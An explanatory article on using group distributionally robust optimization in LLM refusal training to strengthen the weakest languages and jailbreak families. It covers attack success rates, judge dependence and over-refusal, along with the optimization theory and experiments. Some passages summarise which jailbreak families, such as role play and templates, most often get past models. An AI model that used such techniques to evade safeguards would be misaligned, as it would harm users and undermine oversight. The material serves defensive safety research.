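# Group distributionally robust optimization for safety across languages and attack families

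## Refusal training and its weakest languages and attack types

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is a method of training a machine-learning model on examples divided into groups, such as prompts in each language. It lowers the error on whichever group has the highest, while ordinary training lowers the average error over all examples. One possible use is making large language models, the systems behind chatbots, safer. These models refuse dangerous requests more reliably in some languages than in others, and some kinds of trick prompt get past them far more often than the rest.

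### Refusals, jailbreaks and over-refusals

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of general text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, each of which pairs a prompt with the answer they want. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to lower its loss, a number that is high when the model assigns a low probability to the wanted answer. If the model gives the right next word a probability of 50 percent, the loss on that word is about 0.69; at 5 percent, it is about 3.0. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, minimizes the mean loss over all examples.

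Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) describe a typical recipe in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They fine-tuned several models on a mix of refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts and general instructions, and computed the loss only on the words of the answers. A bookshop could use the same method to teach its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The training examples would pair "Who is the murderer?" with a polite refusal and "Who wrote the book?" with the author's name.

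A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A customer might ask the bookshop's chatbot to play the murderer and recite the confession from the last chapter. Jailbreaks that share a technique form an attack family. Role play is one family, rewording is another, and a third adds strings of characters that a program has found by trial and error. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates attack categories from hazard categories, which describe the harm itself, because the same technique can be used for any harmful request.

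The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, according to a judge that is often another language model. If 8 customers in 100 extract the murderer's name, the rate is 8 percent. Over-refusal is the opposite mistake of declining a harmless request, as when the chatbot will not name the author because the question mentions a murder. Both need to be measured, because a system can avoid harmful answers by doing nothing, which Maple and colleagues call being "vacuously safe". *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models with copies whose refusal behavior had been removed, and found that safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in the five other languages tested than in English.

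Attack success rates depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), eight attacks on three models succeeded on average 68.3 percent of the time under one judging procedure, 26.8 percent under a second and 20.0 percent under the strictest. The ranking of the attacks also changed. The attack PAP had the highest success rate under the second procedure, 52.7 percent, but only 6.7 percent under the strictest, far below the average there. Researchers therefore need to choose a judge before they can identify the worst attack family.

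### How an average conceals a weak group

The average loss weights each group's loss by its share of the data. Suppose a group that makes up 2 percent of the data has a loss of 3.0 and everything else has a loss of 1.0, which gives an average of 1.04. Lowering the small group's loss to 1.0 would reduce the average by 0.04, and so would lowering the loss on the other 98 percent from 1.0 to about 0.96. The two changes are equally good under average-risk training, and the second is often easier. The small weight hurts the small group when groups compete for the model's capacity or for training time, since a model with enough of both to fit every example would fit the 2 percent as well.

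Most languages make up only a small share of safety training data. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) note in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* that most existing data for safety training centers on English or Chinese.

The same arithmetic affects testing. Here is an invented result for a model tested on 10,000 harmful prompts in five languages:

| Language | Prompts | Harmful answers | Attack success rate |
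|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| B | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| C | 1,800 | 54 | 3% |
| D | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| E | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 354 | 3.5% |

Speakers of language E have almost no protection, even though the overall rate of harmful answers is only 3.5 percent. Language E accounts for 2 percent of the prompts but a third of the harmful answers. Counting every language equally would raise the average to 14.2 percent, which is high enough to reveal a problem but would not show which language has it.

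Yong and colleagues took published harmlessness scores for four early chatbots in up to ten languages and added each model's lowest score beside its average. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.56, but scored only 62.6 in Bengali. Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.17 and never scored below 70.1, so ChatGPT looks safer by average score and PaLM-2 by lowest score. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.32 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. Meta's Llama-2 had no scores for Arabic or Bengali, so its lowest score doesn't reflect how it performs in those languages.

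Developers still pool languages when they report safety results. Anthropic tested its model Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful prompts in seven languages, and the results table in its 2026 system card gives a single harmless-response rate, 94.67 percent without a system prompt. If each language had the same number of prompts, that rate could mean a failure rate of about 5 percent in every language, or 37 percent in one language and zero in the other six. The second case is unlikely, but the pooled rate doesn't rule it out. The card also gives a pooled over-refusal rate of 0 percent, which means the rate was zero in every language, since rates can't be negative.

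Averages over attacks and models can also hide large differences. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful prompts to eight models with downloadable weights, first plainly and then in the form of eleven jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, an increase of 7.57 points. The increase was about 21 points for the three smallest models and near zero on average for the five larger ones, three of which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues are cautious about that last result because a model may have misread the disguised request or reacted to the look of a jailbreak. Role play and ready-made templates succeeded most often, along with attacks that package the request in a wrapper or schema.

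### Model, language and prompt in one measurement

A model may have a high attack success rate in Swahili because it is unsafe in every language, because it is weak in Swahili in particular, or because the Swahili prompts are unusually hard to refuse. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner cannot tell from one pupil's score of 60 percent whether the pupil is weak or the exam is hard. If many pupils answer the same questions, the examiner can estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the pupils are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

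The prompts came from MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with translations into nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 61 model configurations, producing about 1.9 million responses. The configurations covered 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most of them at four settings for the randomness of the output. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. On a sample of 300, two human evaluators agreed with its safe or unsafe labels 93 and 97 percent of the time.

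For each combination of model, prompt and language, the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability (zero becomes 50 percent, large positive numbers approach 100). The factor α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The other terms are these:

| Term | Belongs to | Meaning |
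|---|---|---|
| θ | a model | its general robustness |
| δ | a model in one language | how much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) it is there |
| β | a prompt | how hard the prompt is to refuse in English |
| γ | a language | extra difficulty for all models and prompts |
| τ | a prompt in one language | any further difficulty of that prompt in that language |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. In an invented example, a model has θ = 0.9 and a prompt has β = −2 and α = 1. In English the bracket is 2.9 and the chance of a safe response is 95 percent. In a language where the model has a deficit of δ = −0.4 and the general difficulty is γ = 0.2, the bracket falls to 2.3 and the chance falls to 91 percent. If this prompt also has τ = 2 in that language, the bracket falls to 0.3 and the chance falls to 57 percent.

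The data alone don't determine how to divide difficulty between γ and τ, because if every prompt is a little harder in one language, either γ or τ could account for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose behavior changed least between languages and held their τ close to zero. For the remaining prompts, they used a statistical assumption that shrinks most values of τ toward zero but lets a few stay large.

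The GPT models often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier studies of low-resource languages (those with little text in the models' training data) would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations were weakest in English, including all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek. Grok answered harmfully 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Failing to understand the Bengali questions could have made Grok seem safer, but correcting for incomprehension changed the rates by less than one point. The pattern also held with a different reference language and on a second set of prompts, where 22 of 53 configurations were weakest in English. The count overstates the number of independent cases because settings of one model behave much alike. Among the 16 models at a single setting, six were weakest in English.

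The difficulty of individual prompts followed the expected pattern more closely. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the 275 non-anchor prompts were harder in a given language than in English, after allowing for that language's general difficulty. The share was 44 percent in Javanese, 34 percent in Swahili and between 17 and 27 percent in the other seven. Bad translation explains some of the extreme cases. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming up a car, so a model that answers it helpfully may be wrongly counted as unsafe. Over the whole set, though, translation quality accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in τ.

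One test of the decomposition is how well it predicts results left out of the fit. When Zhang and colleagues left out a whole language, their formula ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 87.5 percent of the time, while predictions from each language's past failure rate did no better than chance. When a model family was left out, simply looking up how often each prompt had failed in each language worked slightly better than the full formula. The formula describes where failures occur but does little to explain what inside a model produces them.

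All 61 configurations are of models available only through their developers' services. Neuwinger and colleagues found that open models also differ in whether they are safer in English than in other languages. On 200 harmful requests, Olmo 3.1's attack success rate rose from 0 percent in English to an average of 13.7 percent after translation into dozens of languages, whereas Llama 3.3's fell from 13.0 percent to 5.3 percent. Developers cannot predict the weakest language from the amount of text available in it, so they have to measure it for each model.

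### Training for the worst group

The proposal is to treat each language, modality (text, images, speech) or attack family as a group and apply group distributionally robust optimization to refusal training. Training tracks the loss on every group and gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, so a language with 2 percent of the data can count for far more than 2 percent while the model is failing in it. This minimizes the worst-group loss instead of the average loss.

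The contents of each group matter as much as the weights. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that if role play appears in the training data only with harmful requests, a model may learn to refuse role play itself. Group DRO would make that worse, because refusing everything is the quickest way to lower the loss on a group of only harmful prompts. Wu and colleagues put harmful and harmless requests into the same seven prompt styles and, in one version of their training, penalized the model when its decision changed with the style. They mention group DRO as related work but don't use it.

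Nobody appears to have published a test of group DRO in refusal training with languages or attack families as the groups. The evidence comes from related work on group DRO in speech recognition and machine translation, on group DRO as a defense against harmful fine-tuning, and on adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail.

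## The worst-group objective and the algorithm that minimizes it

Group DRO is a special case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for many possible test distributions instead of one. Average-risk training assumes that users' prompts will have the same distribution as the training data. The developer of a multilingual chatbot has little reason to assume this, since one large new customer in Kenya could quickly multiply the share of Swahili prompts.

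### From a set of distributions to a maximum

DRO starts from a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might face after release. It looks for the model whose expected loss is lowest on the worst of them:

minimize over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ℓ is the loss on a prompt x with desired answer y, and E_Q is the average over examples from the distribution Q.

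The choice of 𝒬 determines how cautious the model becomes. If 𝒬 contains every distribution close to the training data, it includes collections of the hardest single examples, which no real population of users would produce. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, followed earlier work in limiting 𝒬 to mixtures of m known groups. A mixture gives each group g a weight q_g, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. If L_g is the expected loss on group g, the expected loss on the mixture is

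q_1 L_1 + q_2 L_2 + … + q_m L_m

A weighted average can never exceed its largest entry, and it equals that entry when the largest group has all the weight. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 in English, 0.5 in Thai and 1.6 in Swahili. If half the users write in English, 30 percent in Thai and 20 percent in Swahili, the expected loss is 0.57. No mix of the three languages can push it above 1.6, and users who write only in Swahili would bring it to exactly 1.6. The maximum over infinitely many mixtures is therefore the maximum over three numbers, and the problem becomes

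minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

If training brings the worst-group loss down to 0.7, the average loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.7 for any mix of the three languages. This guarantee doesn't extend to a fourth language or to a subset of one language. Role-play prompts in Swahili, for example, could have a loss of 3.0 while Swahili as a whole stays at 0.7. Sagawa and colleagues assume the developer knows the group of every training example, but the finished model doesn't need group labels.

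### Updating the weights and the model

The obvious way to minimize a maximum is to find the worst group at each step and train only on that. Sagawa and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm of this kind was unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually. The weights start out equal, and each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a group g at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw one training example from it.
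2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q × ℓ), where η_q is a step size that the developer chooses.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the model by θ ← θ − η_θ × q_g × ∇ℓ. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η_θ is the ordinary learning rate.

In the fourth part, an example from a group with weight 0.6 moves the model six times as far as it would if the group's weight were 0.1. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches of examples. The algorithm's run time is within 5 percent of ordinary training's, because both methods spend nearly all their time computing the loss and its gradient.

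The three languages above can serve as an example. Take a step size of 1 and, for simplicity, use all three losses in each update. The multipliers are exp(0.2) = 1.22 for English, exp(0.5) = 1.65 for Thai and exp(1.6) = 4.95 for Swahili. They sum to 7.82, and dividing each by this sum gives the new weights. If the losses don't change, the weights develop as follows:

| Language | Loss | Start | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
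|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Thai | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The weighted average of the losses rises from 0.77 at the start to 1.15 after one update and 1.42 after two, approaching the maximum of 1.6. With a smaller step size of 0.1, the weights would need 20 updates to reach the values they have here after two.

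Drawing one group at a time makes the weights noisier. If the first draw is Swahili, its weight rises to 0.71. If the first draw is English, its weight rises to 0.38, even though English has the lowest loss. Because losses are never negative, a group's weight can fall only when another group's weight grows. The weights come to reflect the differences in loss between groups over many draws.

The weights depend on the sum of all past losses, so they adjust late when the worst group changes. Suppose that after the second update the Swahili loss drops to 0.4 and the Thai loss rises to 0.6. Thai is now the worst language, but Swahili still has about nine times Thai's weight. Each update narrows the gap between their total losses by only 0.2, so it takes 11 updates for their weights to become equal.

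### What the convergence result covers

Sagawa and colleagues measure progress by the gap between the worst-group loss of the trained model and the lowest worst-group loss that any model of the same kind could reach. After T steps, the expected gap is at most

2m × √( 10 × (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T )

The three constants are upper limits on the size of the parameters (B_Θ), the gradient (B_∇) and the loss (B_ℓ). The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The result applies to a model whose parameters are averaged over all training steps, whereas developers normally keep a model from a single step.

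A more serious limitation is that the proof requires the loss to be a convex function of the parameters. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Such a function has no valley above its lowest point where training could get stuck. The usual loss is convex for a linear classifier but not for a neural network. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless trained neural networks with the algorithm and found that it worked well.

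Later work tightened the bound. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses the group weights that maximize the loss. Their algorithm draws groups in proportion to their current weights instead of uniformly. To correct for drawing some groups more often, it divides the loss by the group's weight when updating the weights. This improves the bound by a factor of roughly √m. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, found that their proof mishandles the dependence between successive steps, and proved a comparable result using a different method. Under the new bound, the number of examples needed to reduce the gap to ε grows as m log m / ε², compared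 with m² log m / ε² for Sagawa and colleagues. For ten languages, that means a tenth as many examples, and no algorithm can improve on the new bound by more than a logarithmic factor. These results also assume convex losses.

For non-convex losses, most proofs show only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be a good model. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a single artificial neuron, under certain conditions on how the data are distributed. It compares the trained neuron with the best neuron, meaning the one with the lowest worst-group loss. Under the group weights least favorable to the best neuron, the trained neuron's loss is at most a constant multiple of the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error. The proof doesn't cover language models, which have billions of parameters,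 so only experiments can show whether the algorithm lowers the worst-group loss in refusal training.

### Why fixed weights may not be enough

A developer could try to avoid the changing weights by choosing a fixed weight for each language in advance and minimizing the weighted average loss. When losses are convex, there is always some set of fixed weights for which the group DRO solution also minimizes this average. Sagawa and colleagues derive this from a standard result in game theory that, under mild conditions, the final value is the same whether the model or the weights are chosen first.

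In an invented example with a single parameter θ, the loss is θ² on the first group and 4(1 − θ)² on the second. Weighting the groups equally gives θ = 0.8, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. Group DRO gives θ of about 0.67, where both losses are about 0.44. Fixed weights of two thirds on the first group and one third on the second would give the same θ, but the developer would have to know them beforehand, and Sagawa and colleagues point out that finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem itself. Common rules, such as weighting each group by the inverse of its size, account for differences in size but not in difficulty.

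When losses are not convex, there may be no fixed weights that produce the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues show this with an example that has two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to one of two other parameter values, θ₁ or θ₂, which both have a worst-case loss of 1.0.

To see why, suppose that θ₁ has a loss of 0 on the first point and 1.0 on the second, that θ₂ has the reverse, and that the compromise has 0.6 on both. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.5 at θ₁ and θ₂ but 0.6 at the compromise. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.3 at θ₁ and still 0.6 at the compromise. For any weights, either θ₁ or θ₂ has an average of 0.5 or less, so minimizing a weighted average never selects the compromise.

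The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues may not find the compromise. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove that every local solution of a DRO problem with finitely many groups is a point where the gradient of some weighted average of the group losses is zero. That point can be a local maximum of the weighted average rather than a minimum. In their example, two S-shaped loss curves both bend downward at the compromise, so every weighted average of them does too. An algorithm that takes steps down a weighted average will move away from such a point. When it raises the weight of the worse group far enough, the model jumps from one extreme setting to the other.

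Słowik and Bottou expect this to be rare in large neural networks, whose loss surfaces tend to be nearly flat in most directions. They conclude that in practice a DRO algorithm of this type differs little from training on a well-chosen mixture of the groups. If they are right, the counterexample matters less for refusal training than the difficulty of choosing the group weights in advance. Group DRO's practical advantage would then be that it adjusts those weights during training, so the developer doesn't have to guess how hard each language or attack family will be.

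### What takes the place of the loss

In supervised refusal training, a group's loss is the mean loss on the target responses to its prompts. A high loss in Swahili can come from the target refusals or the target helpful replies, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model answers harmful requests in Swahili.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a harmful request, the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a set of instructions. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy called the reference model. Its loss on a pair is

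−log σ( β × [ log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)) ] )

Here π(y) is the probability the model gives to an answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability the reference model gives to it. The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected answer is y_l, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely, or the rejected answer less likely, than the reference model does.

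*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss in group DRO. Its algorithm draws examples in proportion to group size and corrects for this by multiplying the loss by N/N_g, the size of the whole dataset divided by the size of the group. A language with 2 percent of the data is drawn about once in 50 times, and its loss is multiplied by 50 each time.

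Refusal training normally starts from the reference model, so the expression in square brackets is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for every pair. At this point, a language in which the model is unsafe has the same loss as one in which it is safe. The weights begin to favor a language only once the model learns that language's preferences more slowly than those of the others.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on the small language model Gemma-2B. They trained the model to prefer each country's most common answer to survey questions, using 309 to 712 questions per country from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The worst loss in any country was lower, and the worst accuracy higher, than with the same training without group weights. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries that started with the lowest accuracy. Their convergence proof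 covers training only the last layer, whereas the experiment adjusted every layer. They note that the method has no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty. The test concerned opinions, so it provides only indirect evidence about refusals.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, called rollouts, and a reward function scores them because there is no target answer to compare them with. The most widely used method for training models to reason is group relative policy optimization, which samples several rollouts for each prompt. It converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the average reward for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. If one rollout of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are about 1.73 for the successful one and −0.58 for each of the rest. Training makes answers with positive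 advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

The names are easy to confuse. Group relative policy optimization and group robust preference optimization both go by the acronym GRPO, and "group" means something different in each:

| Full name | What a group is | What the method does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Group relative policy optimization | several rollouts for one prompt | compares their rewards with each other |
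| Group robust preference optimization | a predefined subset of the data, such as one country | gives more weight to the subset with higher loss |

A rollout group is never a group in the sense of group DRO, although one training run can use both kinds.

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, combine the relative method with weights for different reasoning tasks. They found that the method's loss does not indicate which task needs more weight. If all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. A task on which the model always fails can therefore have the same loss as one it has mastered, so the researchers set the weights from the rewards instead. In refusal training, the equivalent of these rewards would be the share of safe and helpful responses in each language.

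Zero advantages also distort the model update, because a prompt whose rollouts all earn the same reward contributes no gradient. Suppose a batch contains 50 prompts from each of two languages, and 80 percent of the prompts in the first language and 20 percent in the second contribute no gradient. That leaves 10 useful prompts in the first language and 40 in the second, so the first has a fifth of the influence instead of the intended half. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues keep sampling until the useful prompts match the intended weights. This fails for an attack that succeeds on every attempt, because the gradient is zero whatever the weight. The developer would first need some rollouts in which the model refuses, for example by starting with supervised training.

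The weights can also collapse onto a single group, as they nearly do in the three-language example. When Ramesh, Ji and colleagues trained strictly for the worst of three tasks, one task received almost no weight after the early steps. To address this, they base the weights on recent improvement as well as reward, so that a weak task that is already improving gets less extra weight than one that has stalled. A setting called λ controls the balance, and higher values favor the worst task. For problems where one unusual group dominates, Zhang, Bai and colleagues suggest minimizing the average loss of the k worst groups. In the three-language example with k = 2, this average is 1.05, and no language can receive more than half the weight.

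Ramesh, Ji and colleagues tested their method on nine puzzle tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model. At a high λ, it reached 46.3 percent accuracy on the worst task, 16 percentage points above group relative policy optimization with equal task weights and 6 points above DAPO, a stronger variant that discards prompts whose responses all receive the same reward. Raising λ lowered average accuracy. In a smaller test with three tasks, the method improved both worst-task and average accuracy.

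Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, form the groups during training. They sort mathematics problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and a problem changes group as the model improves. Their weights depend on a recent average of each group's loss instead of the running total. With constant losses and a step size of 1, the weights in the three-language example would settle near 0.16, 0.21 and 0.63, and would not continue toward 0.95. Weights of this kind minimize a smoothed version of the maximum,

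(1/η) × log( exp(η L_1) + … + exp(η L_m) )

which exceeds the true maximum by at most (log m)/η. In the example it is 2.06 instead of 1.6, and a larger step size η brings it closer.

In a small study on the MATH benchmark, this smoothed method raised first-attempt accuracy on the worst group from 33.9 to 39.6 percent. A simpler version of group DRO reached 37.7 percent and concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, compared with about 24 for the smoothed method. In the main experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 63.7 percent of problems at least once in eight attempts, up from 56.3 percent.

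Panaganti and colleagues computed their group losses from the relative method's objective, plus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The objection from Ramesh, Ji and colleagues applies here, because such a loss can be near zero for problems the model always fails. The gains show that the reweighting helped, but not that it found the groups with the most failures.

Both reinforcement learning experiments used problems whose answers a program can check. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues consider their reweighting reliable with rewards based on such checks and leave other rewards as an open question. Refusal training usually depends on a judge model. If the judge scores responses in one language or attack family too low, group DRO will give that group extra weight even when the model being trained handles it well.

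## Why worst-group training needs strong regularization

Group DRO sets its group weights from the training losses, and a large neural network can often bring those losses close to zero in every group. If the training losses in English, Thai and Swahili are all 0.001, the worst-group loss equals the average and the gradient is close to zero, so reweighting the groups barely changes the model. The model may still fail on new Swahili prompts because it has memorized the training prompts instead of learning patterns that generalize. This gap between training and test performance is usually largest in the smallest groups.

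Regularization narrows the gap. It includes anything that stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly, such as penalizing large parameters or ending training early.

### Why the weights stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies all methods, including group DRO, that weight the training examples and may change the weights during training. For a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss, it proves that any such method that brings the training loss to zero reaches the same final parameters as average-risk training from the same starting point.

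A small example shows why. A model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and predicts by multiplying each parameter by the matching input and adding the results. The first training example has inputs (1, 0, 1) and target 1, and the second has inputs (0, 1, 1) and target 0. Each training step adds a multiple of these input lists to the parameters, so the parameters always have the form

a × (1, 0, 1) + b × (0, 1, 1)

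To fit both examples, the model must satisfy 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, and the only solution is a = 2/3 and b = −1/3. Putting more weight on the second example changes how training reaches this solution but doesn't change the solution.

Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-risk training, training with fixed example weights, and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They extend the proof to very wide neural networks trained for an unlimited time, provided the example weights settle at positive values. They also show that regularization helps only if it is strong enough to make the model significantly worse on its training data.

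Real training runs are finite, so group weights can still leave some trace.

### The experiments of 2019

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem on three datasets, each with a shortcut that gives the right answer for most examples but not for all:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | tell waterbirds from landbirds | water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
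| CelebA | tell blond hair from dark hair | the person's gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | words such as "never", which suggest a contradiction | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that follow despite a negation |

Each group combines a correct answer with a value of the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet50, an image classifier, on the first two datasets and BERT, an early language model, on the third. The next table gives the accuracy on the worst group of the test data, in percent, first for average-risk training and then for group DRO:

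| Regularization | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With default settings, both methods reached at least 99 percent training accuracy in every group, and group DRO brought almost no improvement on CelebA or MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform similarly under these conditions, but on Waterbirds group DRO gained 17 points with perfect training accuracy, possibly because a classifier with perfect accuracy can still have some loss. If it gives the right one of two answers a probability of 60 percent, it is correct but its loss is 0.51, so the group weights can still influence it.

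The weight penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, after which neither average-risk training nor group DRO could fit the training data perfectly. Average-risk training then fit the smallest groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7 percent on the training data and lower still on the test data. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5 percent, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test data.

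Regularization alone lowered performance on the weakest group, and group weights alone did little to raise it on two of the three datasets. The two work together because regularization makes performance on the training data a better guide to performance on new data, while the weights keep regularization from hurting performance on the small groups.

For BERT, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group results were similar to or worse than those without a penalty. Early stopping worked better. After three passes through the data instead of 20, group DRO reached 77.7 percent on the worst group, while average-risk training stayed at 66.0. This result is the most relevant to refusal training because BERT was the only language model in the study, although it chose among three labels rather than writing answers.

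With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy on the three datasets was only 0.6 to 2.8 points below that of average-risk training with the same number of passes.

The number of passes through the training data can be misleading when groups differ in size. The image models stopped after one pass, instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. But the group DRO algorithm draws from every group equally often, so one pass of 4,795 draws from the four Waterbirds groups would include each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 21 times. The developer of a multilingual chatbot should therefore count how often training repeats the examples in the language with the fewest examples, rather than passes through the whole dataset.

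### Correcting for group size

Even strong regularization leaves small groups with a larger gap. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

minimize over θ: max over g of [ L_g(θ) + C / √n_g ]

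Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant the developer chooses using separate validation data. With C = 2, the best value for Waterbirds, the term is 0.27 for the group of 56 images and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498. The small group now counts as the worse of the two until its training loss is at least 0.23 lower. In average-risk training, the extra terms would only add a constant to the total loss, so they would not affect training.

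The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7. On CelebA, where the gaps between groups were more even, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Raising C to 4 on Waterbirds overcorrected, and performance on the larger groups began to decline.

In a refusal dataset with 100 Swahili prompts and 10,000 English prompts, setting C = 2 would give Swahili a term of 0.2 and English a term of 0.02. Swahili would keep a high weight even if its training loss were as low as the English loss. But the term has no gradient of its own, so it can't help with examples the model has already memorized. Like inverse-size weights, it also ignores differences in difficulty between groups.

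### Balancing the data instead

A simpler way to help small groups is to draw every group equally often and leave out the changing weights. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO, choosing the best regularization for each method:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
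| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling achieved most of the improvement on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI it did worse than average-risk training, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of others.

Later researchers questioned how much group DRO adds. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and ran each combination five times. They included a second form of balancing, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one, and a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which a model has to identify toxic online comments. Their worst-group accuracies were these:

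| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding examples | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Outside MultiNLI, the three methods that use group labels did not differ significantly. Average-risk training also did far better than in the earlier comparison, scoring 79.7 percent on CelebA instead of 47.8. The wider search for settings probably explains much of that improvement, so a weak baseline can exaggerate the benefit of group DRO.

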